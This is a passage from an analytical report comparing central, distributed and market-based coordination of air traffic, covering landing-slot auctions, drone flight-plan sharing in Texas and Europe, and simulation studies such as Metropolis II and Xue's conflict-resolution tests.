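They simulated a day at San Francisco with 591 arrivals, using rationing by schedule and compression as the baseline. When capacity fell by a quarter for four hours, the market reduced delay costs from $72,200 to between $25,900 and $42,500, depending on how they distributed the initial credits. In a severe case, with no landings for two hours and half capacity for the next five, total costs fell by 7 to 18 per cent. Giving every airline equal credits saved the most, but it also raised cancellations from 30 to 51, and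 the simulation counted only passenger refunds as the cost of a cancellation. The baseline also assigned slots without regard to cost, but real airlines rearrange their own flights, so they could probably achieve some of these savings without an auction.

### Iterative Negotiation and Oversight

Bargaining over routes is more complicated because many flights' routes have to fit together. In an existing US programme, airlines submit several possible routes for each flight, and a central command centre chooses among them. *Iterative Negotiation and Oversight* (Im, Clarke and colleagues, 2025) replaces this central choice with negotiation between regional control centres.

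They model the centres in Chicago, Indianapolis and Atlanta, which have to agree on routes for 30 flights that cross all three regions. Each flight has five possible routes, so there are about 10²¹ possible plans. Each centre wants the plan that makes its own traffic simplest. The negotiation proceeds in rounds:

1. Each centre proposes a complete plan, with one route for every flight.
2. The centres bargain over the proposals by offering each other tokens.
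3. A coordinator checks whether each centre can afford the tokens it has agreed to pay. If so, the plan is final.
4. If not, the coordinator gives more weight to the costs of the centres that overspent, and all three propose again.

During the bargaining, the centres take turns naming the plan that gives them the highest value of:

token value × (tokens received − tokens paid) − cost of congestion

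When a centre names a plan, it commits to paying the others more tokens if they adopt it. That makes the plan less attractive to that centre and more attractive to the rest. If the choices start to cycle, the payments change in smaller steps. Bargaining ends when all the centres name the same plan or hardly care which of the remaining plans they get.

The coordinator steers the proposals by changing what the centres try to minimise. In round r, a centre's own congestion gets a weight of 1/r, and a weighted total of all the centres' congestion gets the remaining weight. Each centre considers only itself in the first round, but by the tenth its separate interest counts for a tenth. The coordinator also sets a "tax parameter", κ, which makes a token worth 1/(κ × the centre's token budget). A higher κ makes tokens less valuable, so centres need more of them to compensate each other and are more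 likely to overspend. The negotiation then tends to last longer and give the coordinator more influence.

Im and colleagues prove that the process always ends. Let B be the most that the choice of plan can change any centre's congestion cost. As the centres' aims converge, their proposals become almost equally good by the adjusted measure, and the most that any centre would pay for its preferred plan falls to B/r. Dividing by the value of a token converts this to at most κ × budget × B/r tokens. Once r reaches κB, this is no more than the budget, and the plan becomes final. If κ is 10 and B is 3, for example, that takes at most 30 rounds.

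The published proof does not fully justify the limit of B/r. The fact that each centre makes the proposal that is best for itself supports a limit of 2B/r, which would double the maximum number of rounds but still guarantee that the negotiation ends.

The guarantee about the plan's quality is much weaker. In the worst case for three centres, it allows the total congestion cost to exceed the lowest possible by more than 4B. But the total can never vary by more than 3B, so the guarantee is informative only if the coordinator's weights are fairly even.

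The case for the plans being good therefore depends on the simulations. All 10,000 trials, run with different budgets and values of κ, reached agreement within the published limit on rounds. When tokens were valuable, 98 per cent of trials ended in the first round, before the coordinator had any effect. When tokens had little value, negotiations lasted longer, and 90 per cent ended with less total congestion than the first round's plan. In 79 per cent, congestion was also more evenly shared. At high values of κ, the results were close to those of a central planner and better than those of voting or first come, first served.

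All the trials used the same 30 flights and three centres, so they are better evidence of how the method responds to its settings than of how it would handle different traffic. The centres also have to follow the procedure and optimise the formula that the coordinator gives them. The best results came from long negotiations, in which the centres had largely stopped pursuing their own interests, so these results are partly evidence for central planning. Kim and colleagues consider the method computationally infeasible for trading landing slots.

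### Time, messages and defaults

Im and colleagues' negotiation took a median of 4 seconds on a desktop computer, but 5 per cent of runs took more than about 49 seconds. Nearly all of this time went into computing proposals, and the bargaining usually took less than a millisecond. The figures exclude communication delays, and no people took part. This may be fast enough for rerouting flights around a storm, and perhaps for a conflict eight minutes away. It is too slow for collision avoidance, because TCAS issues its instruction about 35 seconds before closest approach and at least 5 per cent of runs would take longer than that.

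Communication takes longer as the number of parties grows. Ten pilots negotiating in pairs would need 45 conversations. If each conversation had one offer and one reply, a single round would take six minutes at one transmission every four seconds, the rate heard before the Washington collision. If each pilot instead made one offer to everyone, a round would take 40 seconds, but each pilot would have to keep track of nine offers from the others. Computers can exchange messages much faster, as drone operators' systems do, but each additional party can still reject a plan that suits the others.

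Negotiators also need a default, an outcome that applies if they cannot agree in time. In a ground delay programme, each airline keeps the slots it received under rationing by schedule. In Kim and colleagues' market, an airline that doesn't trade keeps its fair share, rounded down to a whole number of slots. Im and colleagues set no separate default. They rely on the proof that talks will end, which would not help if one centre stopped responding.

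The default also affects who gets the better deal, because a party that would do well without an agreement can hold out for more. In the example with four flights, A could demand money from B for the 4:10 slot, and B could wait for the price to fall as 4:10 approached. If they were still arguing at 4:10, the slot would be worthless. Compression avoids this by fixing the terms of the exchange in advance, so B gets the earlier slot and A gets the one B leaves.

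## How competing drone operators share their flight plans

Delivery drones in the United States mostly fly below 400 feet, where air traffic controllers usually don't separate traffic. Several companies may serve the same suburb, and no central authority plans their flights, so each company's software looks up its competitors' plans and fits its own flight around them. The companies rarely bargain, because whoever files first usually keeps the route.

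The procedure for sharing flight plans comes from F3548, an industry standard for uncrewed aircraft systems (UAS) that ASTM published in 2021 as *Standard Specification for UAS Traffic Management (UTM) UAS Service Supplier (USS) Interoperability*. Operators and their service providers coordinate the flights and the FAA oversees them, according to *Unmanned Aircraft System (UAS) Traffic Management (UTM) Activities in the United States* (2025), a paper the US government submitted to ICAO. An operator can hire a provider or run the software itself.

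### What an operator declares

Before a flight, the operator declares an operational intent, which is the volume of airspace and the time window it wants to use. An intent usually consists of overlapping blocks along the route, each with an earliest entry time and a latest exit time. The operator makes the blocks large enough to allow for wind, a late departure, and errors in navigation and steering. Other companies can then plan around the blocks without knowing how accurately the drone flies.

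Under ASTM's definition, two plans "conflict" when a block in one shares at least one point in space with a block in the other and the two blocks overlap in time. "Overlap" is a better word, because the drones might pass through at different moments and never come close.

Dividing a route into short blocks leaves much more room for other operators. Suppose a drone flies 2 kilometres at 10 metres a second, and its operator adds 10 seconds at each end of every time window. With a single block, the operator would reserve the whole route for 220 seconds. With ten blocks of 200 metres, it would reserve each block for only 40 seconds, and the total reservation, measured as distance multiplied by time, would be less than a fifth as large.

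### One flight from request to take-off

Operators find each other's plans through a discovery service, a shared index of who plans to fly where. The index divides the map into cells and lists the flights in each cell, with contact details for the software that manages them. It does not store or process the detailed plans, according to *USS to USS Discovery and Synchronization*, InterUSS's documentation for an open-source version of the service.

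Suppose operator A wants to cross a road junction between 12:03 and 12:05, and operator B has already filed a plan nearby.

1. A's software sends the area and time to the discovery service, which returns the address of B's software. Because the cells are coarse, the service sometimes lists plans that are merely close, but it doesn't miss any that overlap.
2. A's software requests the plan from B's, which returns the blocks and a version number that changes whenever the plan does.
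3. A's software compares the two plans. B has reserved the junction from 12:04 to 12:06, so they overlap for a minute. A's software delays the flight by four minutes, which moves its crossing to between 12:07 and 12:09.
4. A's software files the new plan with the discovery service, along with the version number of every plan nearby. These numbers prove that it has seen the current plans. The plan is now "accepted".
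5. A's software sends the plan to operators that have asked for updates about the area.
6. Before take-off, A's software checks again and changes the plan's status to "activated". It deletes the plan after the flight.

Suppose a third operator, C, looks up the area at the same moment as A and also wants the junction at 12:07. Neither can see the other's plan, because neither has filed yet. A's filing arrives first, and the discovery service accepts it. C's filing arrives a fraction of a second later with B's version number but not A's, so the service rejects it and lists the missing plan. C's software then has to fetch A's plan and choose another time.

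The order of arrival is therefore the tie-break rule, as the transponder address is in TCAS.

C may need several attempts, because any new plan filed nearby makes its list out of date, even if that plan doesn't overlap with C's. If other filings arrive at random, the chance that an attempt succeeds is e^(−t/g), where t is the time C needs to fetch, check and refile, and g is the average gap between other filings. If C needs two seconds, an attempt succeeds 90 per cent of the time when others file every 20 seconds on average, but only 37 per cent of the time when they file every two seconds.

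The discovery service can't check for overlaps because it doesn't have the detailed plans. If C's software fetched A's plan and then filed an overlapping one, the filing would go through. A's software would receive C's plan and could warn its operator, but only after C had filed it. The system therefore depends on every company's software following the rules. Providers in the US network have to pass shared tests before they join, and the FAA reviews each one.

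### When part of the network fails

Several organisations can each host a copy of the discovery service. *Discovery and Synchronization Service Architectural Notes* (Rios, 2024), a NASA paper, explains that the industry wanted this for robustness and to avoid choosing one company as the host. A shared database keeps the copies consistent, so an operator gets the same answer from any of them.

Linked copies protect the network if one host fails. But copies that run the same software could all fail on the same input, as the main and backup flight-plan systems did in Britain in 2023. In September 2025, the US government still listed linked copies among the features it planned to add.

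An operator's own provider can also fail. Under the standard, the operator then can't activate its flights, so they stay on the ground. The problem is harder for other operators if they can't fetch that provider's plans, because someone has to decide when a provider that doesn't respond counts as unavailable. The FAA's *UTM Field Test (UFT) Final Report* (2023) found that this part of the standard needed more work.

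### Priority and the incentive to file early

The standard lets regulators set the priority levels. A lower-priority flight must plan around a higher-priority one, even if the lower-priority flight was filed first. The regulator also decides whether flights of equal priority may have overlapping plans. If they may not, the flight filed first keeps its plan.

The US network began without priority levels. Lamprecht's *SDD v2.0 PRD*, a draft planning document from the drone company DroneUp, gives March 2026 as the deadline for introducing two levels. High-priority flights may overlap low-priority ones, even those already in the air. To use the higher level, an operator must submit a justification to a committee of the network's members. Without such a check, any operator could gain by calling its deliveries urgent.

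First-filed priority is easy to apply, and operators can usually rely on a plan once it is accepted. But it favours businesses that know their schedule in advance. A parcel company may know in the morning what it will deliver at noon, whereas a restaurant learns of an order only minutes before the flight. *Market Design for Drone Traffic Management* (2021) notes that some people consider the rule fair because everyone has the same chance to be first, while others think it disadvantages operators that plan at short notice unfairly. *Optimization-Guided Exploration of Advanced Air Mobility Congestion Management Strategies with Stochastic Demands* (2025) cites research in which fleets' delays varied with when they filed.

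If filing is free, an operator also has a reason to reserve times for flights it may never make. The old American landing-slot rules created a similar problem, because airlines benefited from not reporting cancellations. A fee for unused reservations would discourage speculative ones, but it would also penalise operators that cancel for good reasons such as bad weather.

Operators can also gain by claiming too much space. A large block gives a drone room to drift, but other operators have to fly around it. ASTM intends blocks to be no larger than safety requires. However, its main check measures how often drones leave their blocks, so it can detect blocks that are too small but not ones that are too large.

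The 2021 standard sets no fairness requirements, but it makes providers keep records that could inform future requirements. While the standard was being developed, Wing, the drone company owned by Google's parent, explained that the working group would start with basic features and later add negotiation between providers, partly to make access fairer (Wing, 2020).

### Lotteries, auctions and joint planning

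CNA's *Enabling UTM Airspace Equity Using an Agent-Based Model* (2025), a study for the FAA by a non-profit research organisation, compared first-filed priority with a lottery. Under the lottery, the planner collected each hour's requests and scheduled them in random order five minutes before the hour began. CNA also tested four priority levels and the effect of dividing some flights into three blocks. The planner could resolve overlaps only by delaying departures, and it cancelled flights it couldn't fit into the day.

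These are the average results for simulated days with 250 flights:

| Change to the rules | Share of flights cancelled | Share of flights replanned |
|---|---|---|
| Add priority levels to first-filed | Up 16% | Down 20% |
| Divide flights into three blocks, under first-filed | Down 35% | Up 63% |
| Divide flights into three blocks, under the lottery | Down 22% | Down 5% |
| Replace first-filed with the lottery | Down 84% | Up 86% |

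Priority levels reduced cancellations of high-priority flights by 91 per cent, but total cancellations rose because most flights were low-priority deliveries. Under first-filed priority, each urgent flight could also set off a chain of changes when the delivery it displaced moved to a time that overlapped with another delivery. The lottery limited these chains by protecting flights already scheduled for the current hour.

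The lottery greatly reduced cancellations, probably by delaying flights that would otherwise have been cancelled. CNA states that the lottery also reduced replanning, but the simulation results and the summary of findings show that replanning increased.

The lottery removes the advantage of filing first within each batch, but it works poorly for food delivery because any request filed in the same hour as its departure moves to the next hour. If a restaurant files 15 minutes ahead and its departures are spread evenly over the hour, about three-quarters of its flights will have to wait. An operator could also file several requests for one delivery to improve its odds, unless the rules prevented it.

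CNA also held live trials in Alaska, with 15 real and five simulated flights in each test. In one comparison, the average departure delay was 15 minutes under the lottery and 24 under first-filed priority. But under the lottery, operators waited an average of 36 minutes after filing to learn their final departure time, compared with 12 under first-filed priority. Each figure comes from a single set of flights, so the simulations are better evidence of the general effect. Pilots preferred the lottery because changes came at predictable times.

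On the last day, the pilots could choose when to file and fly, and all of them tried to schedule flights as early as possible. Higher-priority flights kept displacing the commercial pilot, who eventually combined several deliveries into one flight that went outside the approved blocks. In Lewis's terms, the pilot no longer preferred to conform even though the others were conforming. This was only one pilot in a trial, but it suggests that a rule can become less safe if it leaves someone with too little access.

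Planning many flights together could use the airspace better than either method. *Incorporating optimization in strategic conflict resolution for UAS traffic management* found notably less delay in simulations when a computer optimised the plans instead of taking them in the order they were filed. But someone has to collect the requests and run the calculation, which brings back some of the central planning that the network was designed to avoid.

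*Conflict probability based strategic conflict resolution for UAS traffic management* suggests letting operators' planned blocks of airspace overlap in some cases when the drones are unlikely to come close to each other. This could free up airspace without a central planner, but operators would have to share more about where in a block their drones are likely to be.

An auction would give contested airspace to the operator willing to pay the most for it. Supporters consider this fair because only the bids matter, while critics object that some operators have much more money than others. For a short delivery flight, the cost and delay of bidding might outweigh the time saved.

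### North Texas

The first US network grew out of research that NASA began in 2015. In 2023, drone companies asked the FAA to put the system into use and chose the Dallas–Fort Worth area, where their delivery zones were beginning to overlap. CANSO's *Wing Simulating Sharing the Dallas Skies* (2024) lists the operators as DroneUp, Flytrex, Manna, Amazon's Prime Air, UPS Flight Forward, Wing and Zipline, with ANRA Technologies as a service provider.

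The companies had to agree on governance as well as software. Virginia Tech's *First management system for drone traffic soars* (2025) describes their agreement, which covers membership and disputes. One committee admits new members and handles administration, and another develops the technology.

The FAA accepted Wing's and Zipline's services in July 2024, and DroneUp's and ANRA's that October. Five companies took part at first, according to Unmanned Airspace's *MAAP*. Twelve providers had joined by June 2025, and the network had 17 providers and operators by January 2026.

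The most detailed traffic figures come from Flytrex, which began sharing airspace with Wing through the system in May 2025. *Flytrex and Wing Report Zero Airspace Conflicts for Multi-Operator Drone Delivery* (McNabb, 2026) reports about 8,000 flights by the two companies around Little Elm and Wylie in January and February 2026. Both companies flew at the same time on 30 of 31 active days. In Wylie, Wing's base is 1.36 miles from the centre of Flytrex's operations.

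Flytrex reports no conflicts and says the system deconflicted every plan. Because the system is designed to reject overlapping plans, this encouraging result mainly shows that the software worked as intended. It doesn't show how often the companies' first-choice plans overlapped or how much the changes delayed flights, which would be a much better test of whether the airspace was crowded.

Traffic was probably light. Eight thousand flights over 31 days at two sites is about 130 a day at each. If they were spread over ten hours and lasted ten minutes each, about two drones would be in the air at a time at each site. But daily flights more than tripled from January to February. sUAS News' *Flytrex scales shared airspace framework for drone deliveries* (2026) carries a company announcement of nearly 10,000 overlapping flights a month with other operators, a different count from the 8,000 over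 two months.

Accounts also differ on how automatic the system is. Flytrex says operators adjust their flights without manual coordination. CNA, writing in 2025, says that in Dallas, for example, operators resolved conflicts manually, case by case. CNA may have been describing an earlier stage or different operators.

None of the known accidents involved another operator's drone. FLYING reports that an Amazon drone crashed into an apartment building in Richardson, a Dallas suburb, a few months after another hit a cable in Waco. In Arizona, two Amazon drones struck the same obstacle. Sharing flight plans does not prevent drones from hitting buildings or cables.

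### Europe's U-space rules

The European Union's Regulation 2021/664, which has applied since January 2023, made a similar system compulsory in airspace that a member state has designated as "U-space". Most drone operators there need a certified service provider to authorise each flight. Providers exchange information and check for overlapping plans. Special operations such as police and rescue flights have priority, and other requests are first come, first served, so European operators have much the same reason to file early as American ones.

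U-space covers more of the flight than the US network's basic service, because providers must also give drone operators information about nearby traffic during the flight. Crewed aircraft that are not under air traffic control must broadcast their position electronically in U-space so that providers can include them in this information.

Europe's obligations to share drone flight plans take effect only where a government has designated the airspace and certified providers are available. Autonomy Global's *The Global State of UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* calls Europe a regulatory pioneer, but its lead in legislation does not show that more drones share plans there in practice than elsewhere.

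### Aircraft that file no plan or leave their route

The standard separates participating operators' drones only from each other and from crewed flights for which an authority has reserved airspace. ASTM estimates that sharing plans reduces the probability of a mid-air collision by a factor of roughly 100 to 1,000, but the reduction depends heavily on participation and on how often drones depart from their plans.

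Even a few missing operators can limit how much the system reduces collision risk. If 90 per cent of drones take part and all drones mix at random, both drones take part in only 81 per cent of pairs. Even if the system prevented every collision between participants, the other 19 per cent of pairs would keep their original risk, so the total risk would fall only about fivefold. A hundredfold reduction would require at least 99.5 per cent of drones to take part.

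Drones can also leave their declared blocks. In the Alaska trials, strong winds pushed a fixed-wing drone outside its block. User or software errors left some plans overlapping after the system had supposedly separated them. The pilots relied on radio calls and different altitudes to stay safe.

Under the full standard, a drone that leaves its blocks becomes "nonconforming". Its software adds a new block covering where it may go and alerts nearby operators, who can also request its position if that is available. If the drone doesn't return in time, its status changes to "contingent", and it can't resume its original plan. Other operators must plan new flights around it, but operators with drones already in the air decide for themselves whether to change course.

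As of September 2025, the US network had not yet added these alerts. Even with them, the standard doesn't determine which of two drones should turn away in flight. Determining that requires tactical deconfliction, such as detect-and-avoid equipment, and a right-of-way rule like the one US regulators have proposed.

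## Central, distributed and combined control tested on the same traffic

Airliners, delivery drones and landing slots differ too much for their records to show which method of coordination works best. It is fairer to test several methods on the same flights in one simulator. The Metropolis II project did this with drones over Vienna, comparing a central planner, drones that avoided each other in flight, and a combination of the two.

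### Three designs over Vienna

The drones flew below 500 feet at 20 or 30 knots. In the city centre they had to follow the streets, while further out they could fly in any direction, except through a few closed areas. A loss of separation meant coming within 32 metres horizontally and 25 feet vertically. CORDIS's *Metropolis 2*, the European Union's summary of the project, explains that three competing teams each built one design:

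- **Central.** ENAC's planner set every flight's route, height and departure time before take-off. Drones adjusted their speed to reach each point on time, but they did nothing to avoid each other.
- **Distributed.** Nobody checked routes for conflicts before take-off. Each drone avoided others by changing speed or height. Streets were one-way, with cruising heights assigned in advance. A central service still monitored congestion in the centre, and drones could choose to fly around it.
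- **Combined.** A planner took flights first come, first served, and gave each one a free route or delayed it. Drones also avoided each other in flight, and the design left about half of the cruising levels free for this. The planner treated routes through the centre as more costly, so many flights went around it on one-way ring roads.

The researchers used five levels of traffic, from 1,660 to 8,290 aircraft, and ran each case nine times with different random flights. These figures are almost certainly totals for a whole run, although Veytia and colleagues label them as aircraft in the air at the same time. *D3.2 Concept Trade-off Report* (Badea, Morfin and colleagues, 2022), the project's longer account of the results, gives a total of about 6 million flights in just over 1,000 runs, or somewhat under 6,000 a run. If thousands of drones had been in the air at once throughout the hour of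 departures, that total would have been several times higher. If flights lasted about 700 seconds, the average in ENAC's tests, the busiest runs would have had roughly 1,600 drones in the air at once.

### Conflicts, losses of separation and likely collisions

| | Central | Distributed | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicts per flight | Under 2 | About ten times as many in heavy traffic | Under 2 |
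| Conflicts that did not become losses of separation | About 60% | Over 95% | About 90% |
| Losses of separation per 100 flights, at worst | 30–40 | 30–40 | About 10 |
| Flights longer than a 30-minute battery allows | 1.5% | 2% | 18% |

The distributed design had so many conflicts because its drones dealt with each one only when it was seconds away, whereas a planner removes most of them before take-off. Many of the conflicts were also false alarms. The simulator predicted each drone's path by extending its current course in a straight line for 10 seconds, even if the street was about to bend. In the central design, about 60 per cent of conflicts ended without the drones coming too close, although no drone had tried to avoid them.

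The central and distributed designs had similar numbers of losses of separation at most traffic levels, despite the difference in conflicts, but the distributed design had slightly more in the heaviest traffic. CORDIS notes that planning all flights together was no safer than avoidance in flight, even when the simulation contained no random disturbances.

The totals were similar, but the designs differed in how close the drones came to each other. Badea and colleagues also counted likely collisions, in which two drones passed within 1.7 metres horizontally and 0.75 metres vertically. The central design had the most of these at every traffic level, because its drones flew straight through any conflict that the planner had missed. In the other two designs, a drone that reacted too late to stay 32 metres away could still avoid hitting the other one.

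The combined design had fewer losses, but its flights arrived on average at least 10 minutes later than they would have on an ideal route. Even flights that left on time had this delay, because the ring roads were much longer. Nearly a fifth of trips took longer than the drones' assumed battery life, so an operator could not have flown them.

The distributed design spread delay most evenly. The standard deviation of its arrival delays stayed at around 200 seconds as traffic grew, because extra traffic slowed all flights by similar amounts. In the combined design, the standard deviation grew quickly because flights that filed late had to fit around all the earlier ones. At the two heaviest traffic levels, its delays were more uneven than the central design's.

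However, spreading delays evenly is not always fairer. The central planner's delays were less equal by design because it gave urgent flights priority. Badea and colleagues think it balanced equal treatment and priority better than the distributed design did.

### Wind and rogue aircraft

Winds of 1 and 3 knots barely affected the central design, but at 5 knots it had somewhat more losses of separation. Its drones could speed up or slow down to get back on schedule, unlike the aircraft in Tubes, the tightly planned design from the first Metropolis project. But the test was also much easier than the one Tubes faced, because the winds were far weaker and changed only a drone's speed, without pushing it sideways.

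The researchers also added 33, 66 or 100 rogue aircraft, which flew in from outside, crossed the centre along the streets and left on the other side. They changed height at random and did not try to avoid other aircraft. At the second-highest traffic level, about 1,300 ordinary drones would have been in the air at once, so 100 rogues would have made up roughly 7 per cent of the traffic.

Losses of separation rose with the number of rogues in all three designs, but least in the combined one. Likely collisions rose most in the central design, whose drones held their course even with a rogue directly ahead. But because those drones didn't react, the rogues caused no extra delay and no chain of new conflicts. Conflicts rose more noticeably in the combined design, because a drone that moved aside for a rogue could come into conflict with a third aircraft. The combined design still had the fewest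 losses of separation and likely collisions, so avoiding the rogues was worth the extra disturbance.

This result is partly due to where the rogues flew, though. About half of each rogue's path lay over the centre, which the combined design had largely emptied of traffic.

### How much was due to the layout

The same problem affects the main comparison, because each team designed its own airspace outside the centre. The central team used a grid of hexagonal cells, in which drones often had to turn and paths met at three-way junctions. On the combined team's ring roads, neighbouring drones flew in the same direction at about the same speed, so they rarely came into conflict. Both central and combined control could use a different layout.

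Badea and colleagues separated some of these effects by estimating the chance that any given pair of aircraft would lose separation in a 30-second period. If N aircraft are in the air and the chance for each pair is p, then:

expected losses of separation in 30 seconds = p × N(N − 1)/2

| Losses per million pairs in 30 seconds | Central | Distributed | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| City centre, where all designs followed the streets | 75 | 84 | 52 |
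| Outside the centre, where the layouts differed | 88 | 37 | 6.5 |

Outside the centre, the combined design's rate was less than a thirteenth of the central design's. In the centre, it was only about a third lower. The figures for the centre are the fairer measure of what combining the two methods achieved, because the two designs' layouts were nearly the same there.

Suppose that 400 drones are over the centre, which makes 79,800 pairs. The central design would have about 6 losses of separation every 30 seconds, and the combined design about 4. But at its peak, the combined design had only about half as many drones over the centre as the other designs. With 200 drones, the number of pairs falls to 19,900 and the expected number of losses to about 1. In this example, the better method prevents about 2 losses and the detour about 3. The detour moves traffic to the ring roads, which could take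 it with little added risk.

The researchers tried to remove the detour's effect by rerunning the combined design without the penalty on central routes. Delays fell but were still longer than in the other designs. Losses of separation rose in the centre and fell outside it. The researchers ran this version only three times at each of the two lowest traffic levels, which is too little to show how it would compare in heavy traffic.

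Metropolis II is therefore good evidence that planning and in-flight avoidance work better together than either does alone, but the benefit is much smaller than the headline results suggest. The project chose the combined design for its live demonstrations, but Badea and colleagues concluded that none of the three designs was ready to recommend as built.

### Central and distributed control in flight

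In Metropolis II, the central planner acted only before take-off and the distributed drones resolved conflicts only in flight. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of who decides from the effect of when they decide. None of the designs had a central controller who could redirect aircraft in flight, as air traffic controllers do.

*Urban Air Mobility Conflict Resolution*, a 2020 NASA study by Xue, compared central and distributed control, with both acting in flight. The simulated aircraft crossed a flat square 1.5 nautical miles wide at 15 to 30 knots and had to stay 50 feet apart. Xue ran 200 random scenarios at each of 19 traffic levels, from 3 to 70 aircraft.

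Under distributed control, each aircraft applied the same rules, which limited the direction it could turn based on the other aircraft's relative position and heading. It then chose the smallest turn that would resolve the conflict, without information about the others' next maneuvers. The central computer used similar rules but took the most urgent conflict first and checked each solution against other nearby aircraft before moving on.

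With perfect information, 3.2 per cent of scenarios under central control had at least one loss of separation, compared with 3.4 per cent under distributed control, a difference of about 8 scenarios in 3,800. Central control also made detours slightly shorter. Its advantages appeared mostly above 40 or 50 aircraft, when several conflicts were likely to happen close together. With few aircraft, conflicts rarely affected each other, so there was little to coordinate.

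When Xue added position errors with a standard deviation of half a foot, a hundredth of the required separation, central control's lead in heavy traffic fell from about 2 percentage points to less than 0.3. Xue suggests that a mistake about an urgent conflict affects how later conflicts are solved, because the computer fits their solutions around the first. Ordinary satellite navigation has far larger errors than those in the test, but a real system would also keep aircraft farther apart.

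Lost messages did more damage. Central control depends on instructions reaching the aircraft, while under distributed control each aircraft makes its own decisions. With 70 aircraft under central control, 14 per cent of scenarios had a loss of separation when every instruction arrived, rising to 25 per cent when 95 per cent of instructions arrived. When 99.5 per cent arrived, central control's running total of scenarios with losses of separation overtook distributed control's once traffic reached 22 aircraft.

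This part of the test favours distributed control. Distributed control also depends on communication, because aircraft need to know where the others are, but Xue did not run a matching test in which those position reports failed to arrive. A central system can also repeat an instruction. If each attempt had an independent 95 per cent chance of success, at least one of two attempts would succeed 99.75 per cent of the time, provided the conflict left enough time for both.

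### What happens when aircraft follow different rules

Xue also tested whether all aircraft need to use the same rules. Rule set A prevented losses of separation clearly better than rule set B. Xue then assigned A to a random half of the aircraft and B to the rest, with all aircraft still sharing their positions.

The mixed traffic did almost as badly as traffic that used only B. If each aircraft's safety depended only on its own rules, the result should have fallen about halfway between A and B.

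In a large group split evenly between A and B, both aircraft use A in about a quarter of pairs, both use B in another quarter, and the remaining half are mixed. If one aircraft using A were enough to protect a mixed pair, only a quarter of pairs would keep B's higher risk. There was almost no improvement, which suggests that A's benefit depended largely on both aircraft using it. If so, an operator would gain little from switching to A until others switched too, as with other conventions.

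However, the experiment cannot separate the harm done by a poor rule from that done by a mismatch, because B was worse even when everyone used it. A better test would mix two equally good rules, such as turning right and turning left when aircraft meet head-on. If half of all aircraft used each rule, about half of head-on meetings would involve one aircraft of each kind, and both would turn towards the same side and stay on a collision course. Mixed traffic can therefore do much worse than traffic that all follows the poorer rule. The collision at Überlingen came from a mismatch of this kind.

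Negotiation between aircraft might allow different rules to coexist, because each pair could agree on a solution before acting. Xue described such a design but did not test it.

### Learning to share a corridor

Aircraft can also learn shared conventions without anyone writing the rules. *Decentralized Coordination of Autonomous Traffic Through Advanced Air Mobility Corridors* (Aloor and Balakrishnan, 2026) tested this in air corridors, the dedicated lanes that many planners propose for air taxis. The FAA does not expect to provide air traffic control inside these corridors in the long run.

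The study used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions in a simulator and gradually favours those that earn more reward. Aircraft gained reward by approaching and entering the corridor, leaving at the far end and reaching their goal. They lost reward if they came within 300 metres of each other or went through the stages in the wrong order. Each aircraft received data on its own speed, heading and place in the corridor, and on where its two nearest neighbours were. A neural network also passed on some information about aircraft further away. The aircraft were fixed-wing, with a minimum speed of 60 knots, so they could not stop and wait.

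The researchers trained the program with three aircraft and then tested it with three, five and ten, in 100 random trials for each case. The layouts were a single corridor, two corridors in a row, and a corridor that split into two.

| | 3 aircraft | 5 aircraft | 10 aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time in corridors with separation below 300 metres | 1–2% | 6–8% | 12–17% |
| Aircraft that reached their goal within 150 seconds | 90–99% | 88–97% | 83–92% |

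The aircraft never collided and stayed inside the corridor boundaries at least 94 per cent of the time, but separation became much worse with ten aircraft. A 1.6-kilometre corridor has room for only six aircraft in single file 300 metres apart, so the others would have to arrive later, which they could do only by slowing down or taking a longer path. In a real corridor, another system would have to intervene whenever two aircraft came too close.

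The result shows that aircraft can form an orderly flow without a controller directing them in flight. It doesn't show that this works as well as central control, because Aloor and Balakrishnan did not run a central controller on the same traffic. The aircraft also learned their habits together in one training process, and the extra aircraft in the larger tests must have used what the original three had learned. If companies trained their aircraft separately, the aircraft might learn different habits, much like the mixed rules in Xue's test.

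### Why studies disagree

Earlier studies disagreed about whether central or distributed control works better. Xue cites a 2001 study by Krozel and colleagues in which central control was more stable and efficient, and a 2000 study by Bicchi and Pallottino in which distributed control coped better with failures to resolve conflicts. Much of the disagreement is explained by differences in the kinds of failure each study included.

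| Study | What could go wrong | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Krozel and colleagues | Nothing: perfect information, no delays | Central control better |
| Bicchi and Pallottino | Failures in resolving conflicts | Distributed control more robust |
| Xue, without errors | Nothing | Central control slightly better |
| Xue, with lost instructions | Aircraft miss some instructions | Distributed control better in heavy traffic |
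| Ramée and Mavris | Nothing, once a flight plan is approved | Planned flights never lose separation |
| Badea and colleagues | Drones depart slightly from their plans | Similar losses of separation, but more likely collisions under central control |

Central control does well when its information is accurate and aircraft carry out its decisions exactly, because it can consider all the aircraft together. Errors in the information or in how aircraft carry out the decisions weaken that advantage. Xue also cites a simulation of a simple sorting task, outside aviation, that showed the same trade-off. The central system needed less coordination, but the decentralised one handled communication errors better.

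How a study models flight plans makes an especially large difference to its results. Ramée and Mavris's planner approved only flights that would stay clear of all the others, and the simulated aircraft followed their plans perfectly, so planned flights could not lose separation. Their result of zero losses is therefore not evidence that planning is safer. In Metropolis II, where drones needed time to turn and accelerate, central planning left dozens of losses of separation per hundred flights in heavy traffic.

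Results also depend on which program represents each method. Ramée and Mavris tested three planners with up to 300 aircraft in a 20-kilometre square. One kept each flight on a straight path and could only make the aircraft wait. It completed only about 10 flights a minute, however many aircraft were in the air. The two planners that could also change the path did far better, as did a distributed method in which each aircraft steered around the conflicts it detected. The distributed method performed about as well as the best planner until traffic became very dense, when the planner gained a small lead. Testing only the weakest planner would therefore have suggested that distributed control handles much more traffic than central control.

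Of the two distributed methods, the one that assumed each aircraft would do half the work of avoiding the other had far fewer losses of separation, but it also handled less traffic. Both had similar rates of near-collision, which Ramée and Mavris defined as coming within 500 feet. Most of the other method's extra losses were mild. In three-quarters of all losses, aircraft that should have stayed 500 metres apart were still at least 400 metres apart.

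Which design performs best can therefore depend on the measure, even when the flights and programs stay the same. In Metropolis II, central control did about ten times better than distributed control on conflicts in heavy traffic. The two were about equal on losses of separation, and central control was the worst of the three designs on likely collisions.

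## Piloted and automated aircraft in the same airspace

Apart from a few rogue aircraft, the drones in the Vienna simulations met only other drones. Real drones also meet helicopters, crop-spraying aeroplanes, gliders and balloons, whose pilots follow rules written for people who watch for other aircraft by eye.

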